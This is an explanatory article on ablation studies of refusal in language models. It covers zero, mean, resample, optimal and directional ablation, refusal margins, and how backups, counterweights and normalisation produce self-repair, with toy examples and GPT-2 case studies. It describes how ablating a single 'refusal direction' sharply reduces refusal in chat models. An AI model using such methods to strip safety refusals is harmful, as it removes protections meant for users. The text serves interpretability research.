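# Redundancy and self-repair in ablation studies of refusal in language models

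## What researchers remove from a model and how they measure the effect

Chat models such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen decline requests that their developers consider harmful, like a request for a phishing email. Developers produce this behaviour by training the model further after it has learned to predict text, not by writing a refusal rule into the network. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to explain a neural network's behaviour through its internal computations, therefore have to search for the parts that produce a refusal. One of their main tools is ablation, in which they replace the output of one part with an uninformative value and run the model on the same request again to see whether it still refuses. However, a large model may contain several parts that can do the same job, in which case removing any one of them changes little.

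### From a request to the first token of the reply

When a model receives the request "Write an email that tricks people into giving away their bank password", it splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then processes these vectors. Each layer has attention heads, which move information from one token position to another, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a set of neurons that works on each position separately. Each layer adds its output to the vectors it receives, and the running sum at each position is called the residual stream. This view of the model goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

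A component is anything that adds its output to the residual stream. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, use the term for whole layers, single heads and single neurons. The number of components in a model depends heavily on which unit one counts. The models that Li and Subramani (2026) studied in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* have between 234 and 1,188 components if one counts attention heads and whole MLP layers, and between 229,376 and 350,208 if one counts neurons.

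At the last position of the prompt, where the reply is about to start, the final residual stream x is the sum of everything the components have added, with the token's initial vector as one of the terms:

x = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

The model turns x into a prediction in two steps. A normalisation layer divides x by a scale S, which is roughly proportional to the length of x. The model then takes the dot product of the result with a vector wₜ for each token t in its vocabulary. The outcome is that token's logit, a score that can be positive or negative. Apart from a constant,

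logit(t) = (wₜ · x) / S = (wₜ · c₁) / S + … + (wₜ · cₙ) / S

An exponential function converts the logits into probabilities, so the difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities. Suppose "I", the usual opening of a refusal, has a logit of 14 on the phishing request and "Sure" has a logit of 11. The difference is 3, so "I" is about twenty times as likely as "Sure". This difference is the simplest form of the refusal margin.

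Each component has its own term in the sum, but subtracting that term on paper can give a different result from removing the component from a running model. The scale S depends on all the terms, so removing one rescales the rest, which can by itself make up for part of the loss. More importantly, each layer takes the residual stream as its input, so changing an early term also changes later ones.

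### What goes in the place of the removed part

Every ablation replaces the removed value with another, because the rest of the model's computation still needs an input there. Ablation methods differ in which value they substitute.

| Variant | What the model receives instead |
|---|---|
| Zero ablation | A vector of zeros |
| Mean ablation | The component's average output over a set of prompts |
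| Resample ablation | The component's output on another prompt, drawn at random |
| Optimal ablation | The one constant vector that disturbs the model's predictions least, found by numerical search |
| Directional ablation | The original activation minus its part along one direction |

Zero ablation is the simplest method, but zero is not a neutral value for most components. An attention head may add nearly the same vector on every prompt, and later layers adapt to that vector during training, so removing it can disrupt computations unrelated to refusal. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) makes this objection to both zeros and random noise, and prefers mean and resample ablation because they keep the model closer to its usual activations.

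Mean and resample ablation delete only the information that varies across the chosen prompts, and preserve whatever is constant. Suppose a head adds the same push towards "I" on every harmful request and none on harmless ones. A researcher who replaces the head's output with its average over harmful requests alone restores the full push and concludes that the head does nothing. An average over equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests still leaves half of it. Resample ablation is also noisy. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) drew replacements from 15 alternative prompts for each ablation in a model with 7 billion parameters, and the effect still varied substantially from one replacement to the next.

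Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement can do damage. It can delete information the model needed, and it can insert false information, which they call spoofing. If the replacement for a head comes from a request for a cake recipe, later layers receive one signal about baking and many about bank passwords, a combination that may never have occurred in training. Optimal ablation is meant to minimize spoofing. They compared the variants on GPT-2 small, an early and small language model, using sentences where it has to choose the correct one of two names. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 17.7% of that under resample ablation and 33.0% of that under mean ablation. Most of the loss measured by the usual methods on this task therefore came from the inserted value. The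 task is narrow, and the percentages may be quite different for refusal in a modern chat model, but an ablation effect evidently doesn't measure only what the component contributed.

Directional ablation removes something of another kind. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, recorded the residual stream on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged each group and subtracted one average from the other. Scaled to length one, the resulting vector d is the refusal direction. The ablation replaces each activation x by

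x′ = x − (x · d) d

The dot product x · d measures how far the activation x extends along d. Ablation sets it to zero and leaves everything orthogonal to d unchanged. Arditi and colleagues do this at every layer and token position, which sharply reduces refusal in the chat models they tested. Other designs are narrower. In *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, Foo and Lee (2026) ablate one layer at a time in models that take spoken requests, then rescale the activation to its original length. In all these designs, any number of heads and MLP layers may have contributed to the component being removed. Zeroing a head removes one contributor, whereas removing the direction from the residual stream removes the component along d from every contribution made up to that point.

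A finer unit than the head or the layer comes from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, which learns to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few active units out of a very large stock:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here b is a constant vector, each unit has its own direction dⱼ, and nearly all the strengths fⱼ are zero on any given token. Researchers call the units features and label each one by the text on which it is active, so one feature may stand for apologies and another for passwords. To ablate a feature, they set its strength to zero, which amounts to subtracting fⱼdⱼ from the activation. Features are part of the autoencoder, not the language model, and the autoencoder's approximation always leaves some error, so conclusions about a feature depend on how well the autoencoder has captured the activations.

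### Interchange

Interchange replaces a component's activation with its activation on a matched prompt of the other kind. For the phishing request, a suitable match would be "Write an email that reminds people to change their bank password". *How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) runs the swap in both directions. In the necessity test, the model processes the harmful request, but one head receives its activation from the harmless request. In the sufficiency test, the two requests switch roles.

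Frank scores the swaps by how improbable the model finds the answer that it would normally give to the harmless prompt. Let L be that improbability (the average negative log-likelihood per token), so that L is larger on the harmful prompt. Then:

gap = L(harmful) − L(harmless)

necessity = L(harmful) − L(harmful, with the head's activation from harmless)

sufficiency = L(harmless, with the head's activation from harmful) − L(harmless)

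Both results are usually given as a percentage of the gap between the two behaviours. A necessity of 5% means that swapping this one head closes 5% of that gap.

Deletion shows only whether the behaviour survives without a component, while the sufficiency test shows whether the component's activation moves the model towards refusal on a prompt it would otherwise answer. The swapped value also comes from a nearly identical prompt, which minimises conflicting signals. The test needs well-matched pairs, because whatever the two prompts share cancels out and any accidental difference is carried over along with the harmful content. Foo and Lee, who needed such pairs to fit their direction, contrasted naturally worded harmful requests with benign ones from a fixed set of templates, and they concede that part of the contrast may reflect the form of the prompts. Li and Janson add that a matched replacement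 still depends on the original prompt and can therefore preserve some of its information.

### Direct effect and total effect

The direct effect of a component is what its own output adds to a logit, with no other component in between. It is one term of the sum given earlier, with S held at its value in the intact run. On the refusal margin of the phishing example it is

DE(i) = ((w for "I" − w for "Sure") · cᵢ) / S

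Computing it takes only one ordinary run of the model, with no intervention. Frank uses a more careful version that replaces "I" with the average over several refusal tokens and "Sure" with the opening of the model's real answer to the harmless prompt in the pair, then takes the difference between the two prompts.

The total effect is the change in the output when a researcher replaces the component's output cᵢ by some value c̃ and lets everything after it run as it will:

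TE(i) = margin(with c̃ in place of cᵢ) − margin(intact)

*Successor Heads* (2023), a study of attention heads that map an item in a series to the next one, describes how to measure a head's direct and total effects separately. To measure the direct effect, researchers run the model unchanged and swap the head's output for a replacement only in the final residual stream. To measure the total effect, they make the swap at the head itself, so that all later layers work with the altered stream. To measure the indirect effect, which passes through other components, they make the swap at the head and then undo it in the final residual stream.

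If later components did not change, removing a head with a direct effect of 0.5 would lower the logit by 0.5. In Rushing and Nanda's example, the logit falls by only 0.2 because later parts of the model make up for the other 0.3. They call this self-repair. The total effect of an ablation can also be larger than the direct effect. McGrath and colleagues found that ablating early layers had large total effects although these layers had almost no direct effect, as one would expect of layers whose output is used mainly by later layers.

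Removing almost any substantial part of a network does some damage, so a large total effect needs to be compared with a control. For each of six tasks, Li and Subramani selected the heads and MLP layers that mattered most. Zeroing a task's own set lowered accuracy by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than zeroing the other tasks' sets, or 5.4 points more with a second selection method. The importance of the selected parts was therefore largely shared across tasks. Foo and Lee control for general damage by removing random directions, which changed the margin in their main model by no more than 0.02.

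### Refusal margin and refusal rate

A refusal can begin with more than one word, so in practice the margin covers two lists of tokens. Foo and Lee put "I", "Sorry", "Unfortunately", "Cannot" and a few others on the refusal list R, and "Sure", "Here", "Certainly" and similar openings on the compliance list C. With zₜ for the logit of token t at the first position of the reply,

margin = log Σ(t in R) exp(zₜ) − log Σ(t in C) exp(zₜ)

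With one token on each list, this is again the difference between two logits. In the replies they recorded from one model, all 300 refusals opened with "I'm" and none of the 180 compliant answers began with "I". Arditi and colleagues use a related quantity, the log-odds of the refusal tokens against all other tokens in the vocabulary, with a separate short list of refusal tokens for each model family. A drop of 5 on one scale may not equal a drop of 5 on the other.

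The refusal rate is the share of prompts on which the full written reply counts as a refusal, so it depends on who or what classifies the replies. Arditi and colleagues search each reply for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". They acknowledge that this cannot establish whether a reply without such phrases is coherent or harmful, so they also use a second model to classify the content. Softer replies are a problem for either approach. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) studies the Gemma-2-9B-IT chat model and uses a language model to sort its replies into refusals, deflections (a change of topic or framing without an explicit no) and neither. One ablation reduced refusals of harmful prompts from 100% to 75%, with 15% of replies becoming deflections and 10% neither. If deflections count as refusals, the rate fell to 90%.

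The margin is more sensitive than the refusal rate because it changes by degrees, while the rate changes only when the margin falls far enough to change the response. If an ablation lowers the margin on the phishing request from 10 to 2, the model will most likely still write "I cannot", and the refusal rate will not change. Foo and Lee found that removing a direction lowered the margin by between 5.56 and 7.69 across four models, but the share of refusals that turned into harmful answers was 0.75, 0.49, 0.10 and zero. The model with the 0.10 share started from a margin of 13.12, so a drop of 7.69 would leave it well above zero, although the two figures come from separate runs and the comparison is rough.

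Very low refusal log-odds do not guarantee compliance. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) reports that ablating 3,000 selected connections between components lowered the mean refusal log-odds on 64 harmful prompts from 4.9 to −9.7, but the model still refused 20.3% of the time. Perhaps a minority of prompts still had high log-odds, or some replies opened with an innocuous word and turned into refusals later. Either way, researchers need to check the written replies before making claims about what the model writes.

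### What researchers infer from the result

A model may still refuse after losing a component involved in refusal, because other components compensate or because the refusal margin was large enough to absorb the loss. Researchers commonly conclude from unchanged refusal that the component was not involved, but McGrath and colleagues caution against equating a weak ablation effect with unimportance. Refusal can also disappear when the removed component only passed on a signal that other components had computed, or when the removal did general damage. Losing refusal therefore doesn't show that the model computes refusal in that component, although this is also a common conclusion. For this reason, Foo and Lee claim to have located what the refusal margin depends on, not where the model computes refusal.

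## Six reasons why removing a component may change little

There are at least six reasons why refusal can persist after a contributing component is removed, and they call for different follow-up experiments. The reasons are easiest to tell apart in a toy model small enough to work out by hand.

The toy model has received a harmful request, and it refuses if its refusal margin is above 0. When intact, its margin is 6. A researcher removes component A first. B is another component, and a and b are the amounts that A and B write. Removing a component means setting its output to 0, which is a neutral value here. Only the rule for computing the margin from a and b differs between cases.

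### Losses that the measure misses

In the simplest case, component A writes 2, component B writes 4, and the refusal margin is their sum. B writes 4 whether or not A is present. Removing A leaves a margin of 4 and removing B leaves 2, so the model still refuses in both cases. Removing both leaves 0, and the model complies.

The refusal rate over many such requests is saturated, meaning stuck at its maximum, for every margin above 0. It is therefore 100% for the intact model, 100% without A, 100% without B and 0% without both. A and B each contribute their own share, and nothing makes up for the loss of either, but the refusal rate is too insensitive to show this. As a result, A and B appear able to stand in for each other.

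Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that an all-or-nothing measure can make a component look unimportant if removing it has an effect short of the threshold, or like the whole mechanism if removing it happens to cross the threshold. In the toy model, A seems irrelevant if it is removed before B and decisive if it is removed after B. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend continuous measures for finding components, and accept discrete ones for checking a finished explanation.

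A graded measure can saturate too. The log-probability of a refusing token barely changes while that token is by far the most likely. If "I" and "Sure" were the only possible first tokens, reducing the margin from 6 to 4 would lower the probability of "I" from 99.8% to 98.2%, and its logarithm by only 0.016. Reducing the margin further to 0 would lower the logarithm by almost 0.7. A graded measure may also match the written replies only loosely. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) measures refusal in the chat model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by the log-probability of "I can't". That phrase accounts for about 88% of the refusals in a labelled set of 11,000 prompts, but on a balanced sample a refused prompt scored higher than an answered one in only about 76% of pairs.

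Distributed encoding looks similar but has a different cause. Suppose twelve heads, including A and B, write 0.5 each, and none compensates when others are removed. The margin is 6 with all twelve, 5.5 without A or without B, and 5 without both. Even the margin changes little when one head is removed, because each head holds a twelfth of the signal, and in a real experiment variation between replacement values could easily hide a loss that small. The losses add up, so a researcher can find the heads by removing them in groups. With eleven removed, the margin is still 0.5 and the model still refuses. If the researcher measures only the refusal rate, whichever head remains will therefore seem to carry refusal by itself.

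### Two components that can each keep the refusal going

Suppose now that A writes 6 and B writes 5 into a part of the residual stream that has no direct effect on the margin. A later MLP layer reads both and adds the larger of the two amounts to the margin:

margin = max(a, b)

The margin is 5 without A, 6 without B, and 0 without both. B writes 5 whether or not A is removed. Either component alone is enough for a refusal, and removing just one lowers the margin by at most one point.

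Removing a component may change little because the effect is overdetermined, meaning that another component would have produced it anyway. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) illustrates overdetermination with a standard example in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle. If a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened, neither rock is a cause. Ablating components one at a time applies the same definition to a network, so if either of two components would produce refusal alone, it identifies neither as a cause.

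A backup produces the same margins by another route. A is now the primary component and writes 6 straight to the margin. B writes 0 while A is present, and 5 if the request is harmful but A's signal is missing. One rule that has this result on harmful requests is

b = max(0, 5 − a), with margin = a + b

The margin is 5 without A, 6 without B, and 0 without both. Removing A raises B's own output from 0 to 5. A has a direct effect of 6, but removing it lowers the margin by only 1, so self-repair is 5.

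Mueller classes backups as preemption, as when Suzy's rock breaks a bottle that Billy's rock, just behind it, would otherwise have broken. He expects single ablations to reveal the primary component and miss the backup. In the toy model, ablating A reveals its role only to the extent that B fails to make up for the loss. If B wrote 6 in A's absence, removing A would change nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda make a similar point about real models, where backups usually make up for only part of the loss, so ablation still reveals the primary component.

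The resemblance between these two cases goes further than the three removals. For every value of a from 0 upwards,

a + max(0, 5 − a) = max(a, 5)

The left side is the margin with a backup, and the right side is the margin when either component suffices and B writes 5. A researcher who turned A down gradually would record the same margins in both cases. Removing B first doesn't distinguish them either, because the margin is then a in both. The researcher has to look at B's output to tell them apart.

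### A component that pushes the other way, and a change of scale

Another component may partly cancel the primary component's output even in the intact model. Suppose A writes 5, other components write 3, and B writes −0.4 times whatever A writes, which is −2 in the intact model. The margin is 5 + 3 − 2 = 6. Removing A takes away 5 but also changes B's output from −2 to 0, so the margin falls by only 3, to 3. Removing B alone raises the margin to 8, and removing both leaves 3.

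Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, define a counterweight by this fixed negative gain, which operates in both the intact and the damaged model. They argue that much of what researchers have taken for backups switching on is the release of counterweights. Opposing components also make it harder to tell whether a researcher has found the complete mechanism. If a researcher keeps A's 5 points and one of the other components' 3 but drops B, the margin is 5 + 1 = 6, the same as in the intact model, even though two points of support for refusal and all of the opposition are missing. Heimersheim and Nanda describe this problem as unsolved.

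In the last case, the final normalisation makes up for part of the loss, and no component changes its output. Suppose A, B and the rest of the model each write 4, and the normalisation divides the total of 12 by a scale S of 2. The margin is 6, and each contributes 2. Because S grows with the length of the residual stream, removing A can lower it, say to 1.6. The margin is then 8 / 1.6 = 5, so it falls by 1 instead of 2. B still writes 4, but now contributes 2.5. Removing only B has the same effect. If S falls to 1.25 when both are removed, the margin is 4 / 1.25 = 3.2.

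Rushing and Nanda derive the change in a logit when the normalisation is the only thing that responds. It holds for the margin as well, since the margin here is a difference between logits. With S′ for the scale after the ablation and ΔDE for the change in the component's direct effect,

change = (S/S′ − 1) · margin + (S/S′) · ΔDE

In the toy model this is 0.25 · 6 + 1.25 · (−2) = −1. The first term is the gain from scaling up what was already there, and the second is the loss of the component's contribution, which the rescaling also enlarges. Removing a component shortens the residual stream if its output points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream. Rushing and Nanda think this is common because components are often correlated. If an ablation lengthens the stream, the normalisation weakens the remaining signal.

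### The six cases side by side

The table gives the margin after each removal, starting from 6. The excess joint loss is the loss from removing both components minus the sum of the losses from removing each one alone, so it is 0 if the separate losses add. In the last column, the researcher removes A but holds B's output at its value in the intact model.

| Case | Without A | Without B | Without both | Excess joint loss | B's own output, before and after A goes | Without A, B held fixed |
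|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insensitive measure | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4, then 4 | 4 |
| Distributed encoding | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5 | 0 | 0.5, then 0.5 | 5.5 |
| Either suffices | 5 | 6 | 0 | 5 | 5, then 5 | 5 |
| Backup | 5 | 6 | 0 | 5 | 0, then 5 | 0 |
| Counterweight | 3 | 8 | 3 | 2 | −2, then 0 | 1 |
| Normalisation | 5 | 5 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 4, then 4 (worth 2, then 2.5) | 5 |

Removing A alone leaves a margin of 5 in half of the cases. The refusal rate distinguishes the cases even less well. In three of them (an insensitive measure, two components that each suffice, and a backup), the model refuses after either component is removed alone and complies after both are removed. In the others, it refuses whether one or both are removed.

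Recording the margin and removing both components separates the two additive cases, which have no excess loss, from the other four. Excess losses occur in trained networks. Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, trained models to reverse and to sort sequences, and found that ablating a group of early-layer components together did 14 times the damage that the individual ablations predicted. Joint removal can also do less damage than expected. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, used GPT-2 small and the same two-name task as Li and Janson. Ablating all 144 attention heads lowered the model's preference for the right name by 3.68, less than ablating only the 26 heads that earlier research had identified as responsible for the task. This could happen if some of the other heads lower that preference.

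They also prove that the joint loss for a set of components equals the sum of the single losses plus one interaction term for every group of two or more. For twelve heads there are 4,083 such terms. In the toy version of distributed encoding they are all 0, so the single losses add up to the joint loss, but a researcher can't tell from the single losses that the interaction terms are 0.

An excess loss does not identify its cause, so the researcher has to study B. One option is to compare the effect of removing B before and after removing A. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) searches for backups this way, ranking components by how much their ablation effect grows once a primary set is missing. The paper proves that measuring each component in the intact model can be insufficient to find backups, because a fully dormant backup can match an irrelevant component in its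 activation, the effect of removing it and the output's sensitivity to it. In the toy model, the effect of removing the backup grows from 0 to 5. It also grows from 0 to 5 when either component suffices, so growth alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

Gong and colleagues also use a freezing test, shown in the table's last column, that does separate them. If B is a backup, holding it at its old output of 0 prevents it from responding, and the margin drops from 5 to 0. If B was already writing 5, holding it at 5 leaves the margin unchanged. Freezing a counterweight also lowers the margin, from 3 to 1, so a drop shows that B's response matters but not whether B is a backup or a counterweight. In the toy case, removing B from the intact model distinguishes the two, because only removing a counterweight raises the margin.

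Ahmad and colleagues separate backups from counterweights by weakening A in steps. If A's output falls from 5 to 2.5 to 0, the counterweight shrinks in proportion, from −2 to −1 to 0. The backup in the toy model writes nothing until A's output has fallen from 6 to below 5. Deleting A outright skips the part of the range where the two behave differently.

The normalisation case needs another control, in which the researcher repeats the ablation with S fixed at its intact value. Gong and colleagues did this to check that rescaling did not account for the backups they had found. With S fixed at 2, removing A leaves 8 / 2 = 4, and the loss equals A's direct effect.

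### AND, OR and additive gates

Researchers rarely start with a particular pair of components to test. They search the whole model for a circuit, the part of the network that carries out a given task, and the usual searches remove one part at a time. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) introduces ACDC, an algorithm that automates this search for the connections between components. ACDC starts at the output and works backwards, overwriting each incoming connection with an activation from another prompt. If the output changes by less than a set threshold, it permanently removes the connection.

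In the toy case where either component suffices, ACDC with a threshold of 2 finds only one of the two. If it tests A first, removing A lowers the margin from 6 to 5, so ACDC discards A. Removing B then lowers the margin from 5 to 0, so ACDC keeps B. If it tests B first, the margin stays at 6, so ACDC discards B and keeps A. A researcher who tests each component separately, restoring it before testing the next, would discard both.

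*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analyses such failures by sorting a component's inputs into three kinds of gate. In an AND gate, the receiving component affects the output only if all its inputs are present. In an OR gate, any one input is enough. In an additive gate, or ADDER, each input contributes its own amount. The toy case in which either component suffices is an OR gate, while the insensitive measure and distributed encoding are additive gates. With an AND gate, removing components one at a time overstates their combined effect. If the margin were 6 with both A and B and 0 otherwise, removing either would lower it by 6, so the two effects would add up to 12.

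Chen and colleagues built each gate into a one-layer network with two heads that write 1 each. For the OR gate, the next step turns the sum x of the heads' outputs into

1 − max(0, 1 − x)

The output is 1 with one head or both, and 0 with neither. None of the main types of search found both heads. ACDC found one, and which one depended on the order of testing. A method that learns which connections to keep, with a penalty for keeping more, also found one, depending on its random starting values. A method that estimates each effect from the slope of the output found neither, because the output is flat when both heads are present and a small change in either makes no difference. Slopes can also mislead when the later layer takes the larger of two amounts. If A is 6 and B is 5, the output follows A alone, so a slope estimate gives A credit for all 6 points and B for none.

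Frank's sufficiency test avoids the problem with OR gates. Heimersheim and Nanda call this kind of test denoising, and the necessity test noising. In the toy model, suppose A and B write 0 on a harmless request. Copying A's activation from the harmful request into the harmless run raises the margin by 6, and copying B's raises it by 5, so the test detects both components. Denoising fails on an AND gate, because restoring one input has no effect while the other is missing. Chen and colleagues therefore run both searches. They label a connection as part of an OR gate if only denoising finds it, part of an AND gate if only noising finds it, and additive if both do.

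They tested these labels on GPT-2 small by removing either one or two connections into the same component. Removing one OR connection changed the model's predictions very little. Removing one AND connection did about as much damage as removing two, while removing two additive connections did clearly more than removing one. These results follow partly from how the labels were assigned, since a connection gets the OR label only if noising has failed to find it. Other evidence is more independent. In the two-name task, the inputs of an OR gate nearly always came from heads to which earlier research had assigned the same function, and the inputs of an AND gate from heads with different functions. Searches that used noising alone were also less stable across random seeds. With the method that learns which connections to keep, the resulting circuits of 1,000 connections differed from one another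 by about 90 more connections than circuits found by combining both tests. This is expected if each run keeps an arbitrary member of each OR gate.

Denoising does not find a dormant backup. In the toy model, the backup writes 0 on the harmful request while A is present, so copying its activation into the harmless run adds nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of backups as OR gates, which fits the results of removing them but not this denoising result. Mueller suggests also forcing high activations into inactive components. This would expose the backup, but it would also find components that could push the model towards refusal and never do so in practice.

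Noising and denoising can also disagree about which components matter most. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked attention heads using both tests. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.996 on sentence pairs that differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. On the two-name task with more heavily altered prompts, the correlation was 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. They show that the disagreement depends partly on how far the swapped activations are from the originals. Harmful and harmless requests often differ by more than one word, so studies of refusal have reason to run both tests.

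It is unclear how common OR gates are in large language models. Mueller wrote in 2024 that researchers had documented backups but not simultaneous overdetermination, and that several causes of one effect are usually additive. Some candidates have appeared since. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports a circuit of three connections for the two-name task in which removing any one connection leaves performance essentially unchanged. Removing all three from larger circuits for the same task cut their average accuracy to 52.3%. However, the three are not indispensable, because when the task was split into its two sentence patterns, a search barred from using them still found small circuits that worked for each pattern.

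Searching directly for groups of redundant components takes a lot of computation. The largest of Li and Subramani's models has 1,188 heads and MLP layers, which form 705,078 pairs, and a group may have more than two members. With backups, a researcher can remove the known primary components and look for whatever becomes important afterwards. Mueller points out that overdetermination offers no such starting point, because no member of the group stands out in the intact model.

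## Self-repair: later components change when an earlier one is removed

Researchers came across self-repair while studying a task unrelated to refusal. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) wanted to explain how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so the model has to avoid repeating "John". Several studies in the previous sections reused this two-name task.

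### Name movers and their backups

Wang and colleagues measured performance by the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one, which works like a refusal margin. This difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, numbered from 0, so head 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9. Wang and colleagues traced the task to 26 heads, which work in three steps. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice. Others carry this information to the last position, where it steers attention away from "John". Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, called name movers, then attend to the remaining name and raise its logit. If a name mover attends only to a given name, that name is among the five highest logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

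Two more heads, 10.7 and 11.10, also attend to the correct name but lower its logit. Wang and colleagues called them negative name movers and speculated that they reduce the model's loss on wrong guesses by keeping its confidence down.

To check whether they had missed any copies of the name movers, they removed all three at once. They replaced each head's output with its average over sentences of the same form containing three unrelated names, which removes the information about who is who but preserves the grammar. They expected the task to fail, but the logit difference dropped by only 5%, from 3.56 to about 3.4. When they measured each head's direct effect again, heads that had contributed little were now the largest contributors. They called eight of these heads backup name movers. Of the two negative heads, one opposed the right name less than before, and the other, 10.7, now slightly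 favoured it.

Four of the eight backups attend to the right name and copy it much as the name movers do. Two attend equally to both names and copy both, one favours the wrong name, and one attends to the second "John" and lowers its logit. Wang and colleagues chose the eight by a cut-off on their effect after the removal, and describe the choice as arbitrary. Two of the eight, 9.0 and 9.7, are in the same layer as name movers 9.6 and 9.9, and the third name mover is a layer later. All heads in a layer read the same input, so removing the three name movers cannot have changed what 9.0 and 9.7 write. These two are on the list because of how much they contribute after the removal, which isn't evidence that they responded to it.

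Two re-analyses from 2026 disagree about what the responding heads do. Gong and colleagues treat the backups as dormant heads that switch on, while Ahmad and colleagues class seven of the ten heads they could test as counterweights.

Self-repair also limits how far a circuit can explain a model. The circuit's 26 heads, which already include the eight backups, reach 87% of the full model's logit difference when run alone. Wang and colleagues then searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently, and found differences of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The circuit describes the intact model fairly well, but it can be a poor guide to what the model does after an ablation.

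### Compensation between whole layers

McGrath and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in a much larger model, a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model from Google DeepMind. They used 1,209 prompts that require a fact, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and measured the logit of the token the intact model rated most likely. Ablating a layer should reduce that logit by at least the layer's direct effect on it, because the ablation also disrupts later layers that use its output, but for most prompts and layers the reduction was smaller.

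To find out why, they recorded the direct effect of every attention and MLP layer in the intact model. Then they ablated one attention layer, ran the model again and recorded all the direct effects a second time. The sum of the changes in later layers is the compensation:

compensation = Σ (direct effect after the ablation − direct effect before), over all later layers

McGrath and colleagues did this for every layer and every prompt. In their illustrative examples, one later attention layer, layer 20, contributed much more after the ablation, while the other attention layers barely changed. They called this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. Several late MLP layers lowered the logit of the most likely token in the intact model, which the paper calls "erasure," and they lowered it less when the ablation had removed part of the support for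 that token.

Compensation was most regular in the middle layers, where it made up for about 70% of the loss. If a middle layer's direct effect on the logit is 2, ablating it lowers the logit by about 0.6. A straight line relating direct effect to compensation had a slope below 1 at every layer after layer 13, so the repair was incomplete. The line fitted best at layer 23 of 32, where it accounted for 92% of the variation.

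This 92% is little evidence that layers take over from one another, because almost all of the compensation at layer 23 came from MLP layers that reduced their erasure. Later attention layers contributed more when the ablated layer came before layer 23. McGrath and colleagues include both responses in their headline figures, although only the attention response resembles a backup. They also ablated whole attention layers, each containing many heads, so they could not tell which heads responded or whether the responding layer also replaced information that later layers needed.

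### Copy suppression

In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) explained what one of the two negative heads in GPT-2 small does. When earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text, head 10.7 attends back to the earlier occurrence and lowers that token's logit. On "All's fair in love and", for example, the earlier layers predict "love" again, and the head lowers the logit of "love", which makes "war" more likely.

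In a sample of the completions where the head mattered most, 80% fitted this account. The head's weights fit it too. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, a residual stream that predicts a token makes the head attend most strongly to that same token, and for 84.7% the attended token is among the ten whose logits the head lowers most. Deleting everything the head does apart from copy suppression preserved 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions over ordinary web text. The figure falls to 45% when the measure counts the size of every change in the model's loss, including changes that cancel on average.

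A head that opposes predictions made earlier will automatically produce self-repair. If the name movers don't predict "Mary", there is nothing for head 10.7 to suppress, so removing the name movers also removes the opposition to them. McDougall and colleagues measured how much of the repair in the two-name task comes from this. They recorded each later head's contribution to the logit difference before and after removing the name movers, and defined the head's share of the repair as

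share = (contribution after − contribution before) / Σ (contribution after − contribution before), over all later heads

Under this definition, a negative head that goes from −2 to −1 counts as much as a backup head that goes from 0 to 1. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 together accounted for 39%. The sum in the denominator also includes heads whose contribution fell, so the shares of the heads whose contribution rose can add up to more than 100%.

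To confirm that the name movers drive the suppression, they replaced only the signal that the negative heads receive from the name movers, using the signal from sentences about unrelated people instead. The two negative heads then attended almost equally to both names, with the difference in attention falling to 0.08 for head 10.7 and 0.0006 for head 11.10. Both heads are counterweights, as defined in the previous section.

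When a name mover copies a name, the negative heads attend more to that name and the backup heads attend less, so removing the name movers makes the backups attend more to "Mary" and copy it. Most of the backups changed little when the residual stream direction that directly raises the logit of "Mary" was removed from the signal they receive. Some other part of the name movers' output must therefore control them, but McDougall and colleagues did not identify it.

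Components that suppress an output can also compensate for each other. When head 10.7 is removed, head 11.10 suppresses the copied prediction more strongly. A researcher who ablates only 10.7 will therefore underestimate how strongly the model suppresses copying. The same could happen with refusal if several components lower the refusal margin.

### Self-repair on ordinary text

The two-name task and the factual prompts are both narrow, and the models might behave differently on other text. Rushing and Nanda therefore measured self-repair on a million tokens of The Pile, the broad collection of text on which the Pythia models were trained, and repeated the measurement on other models, including GPT-2 and Llama-7B. They replaced one head's output at a time with its output on unrelated text and followed the logit of the token that actually came next. Their definition is

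self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

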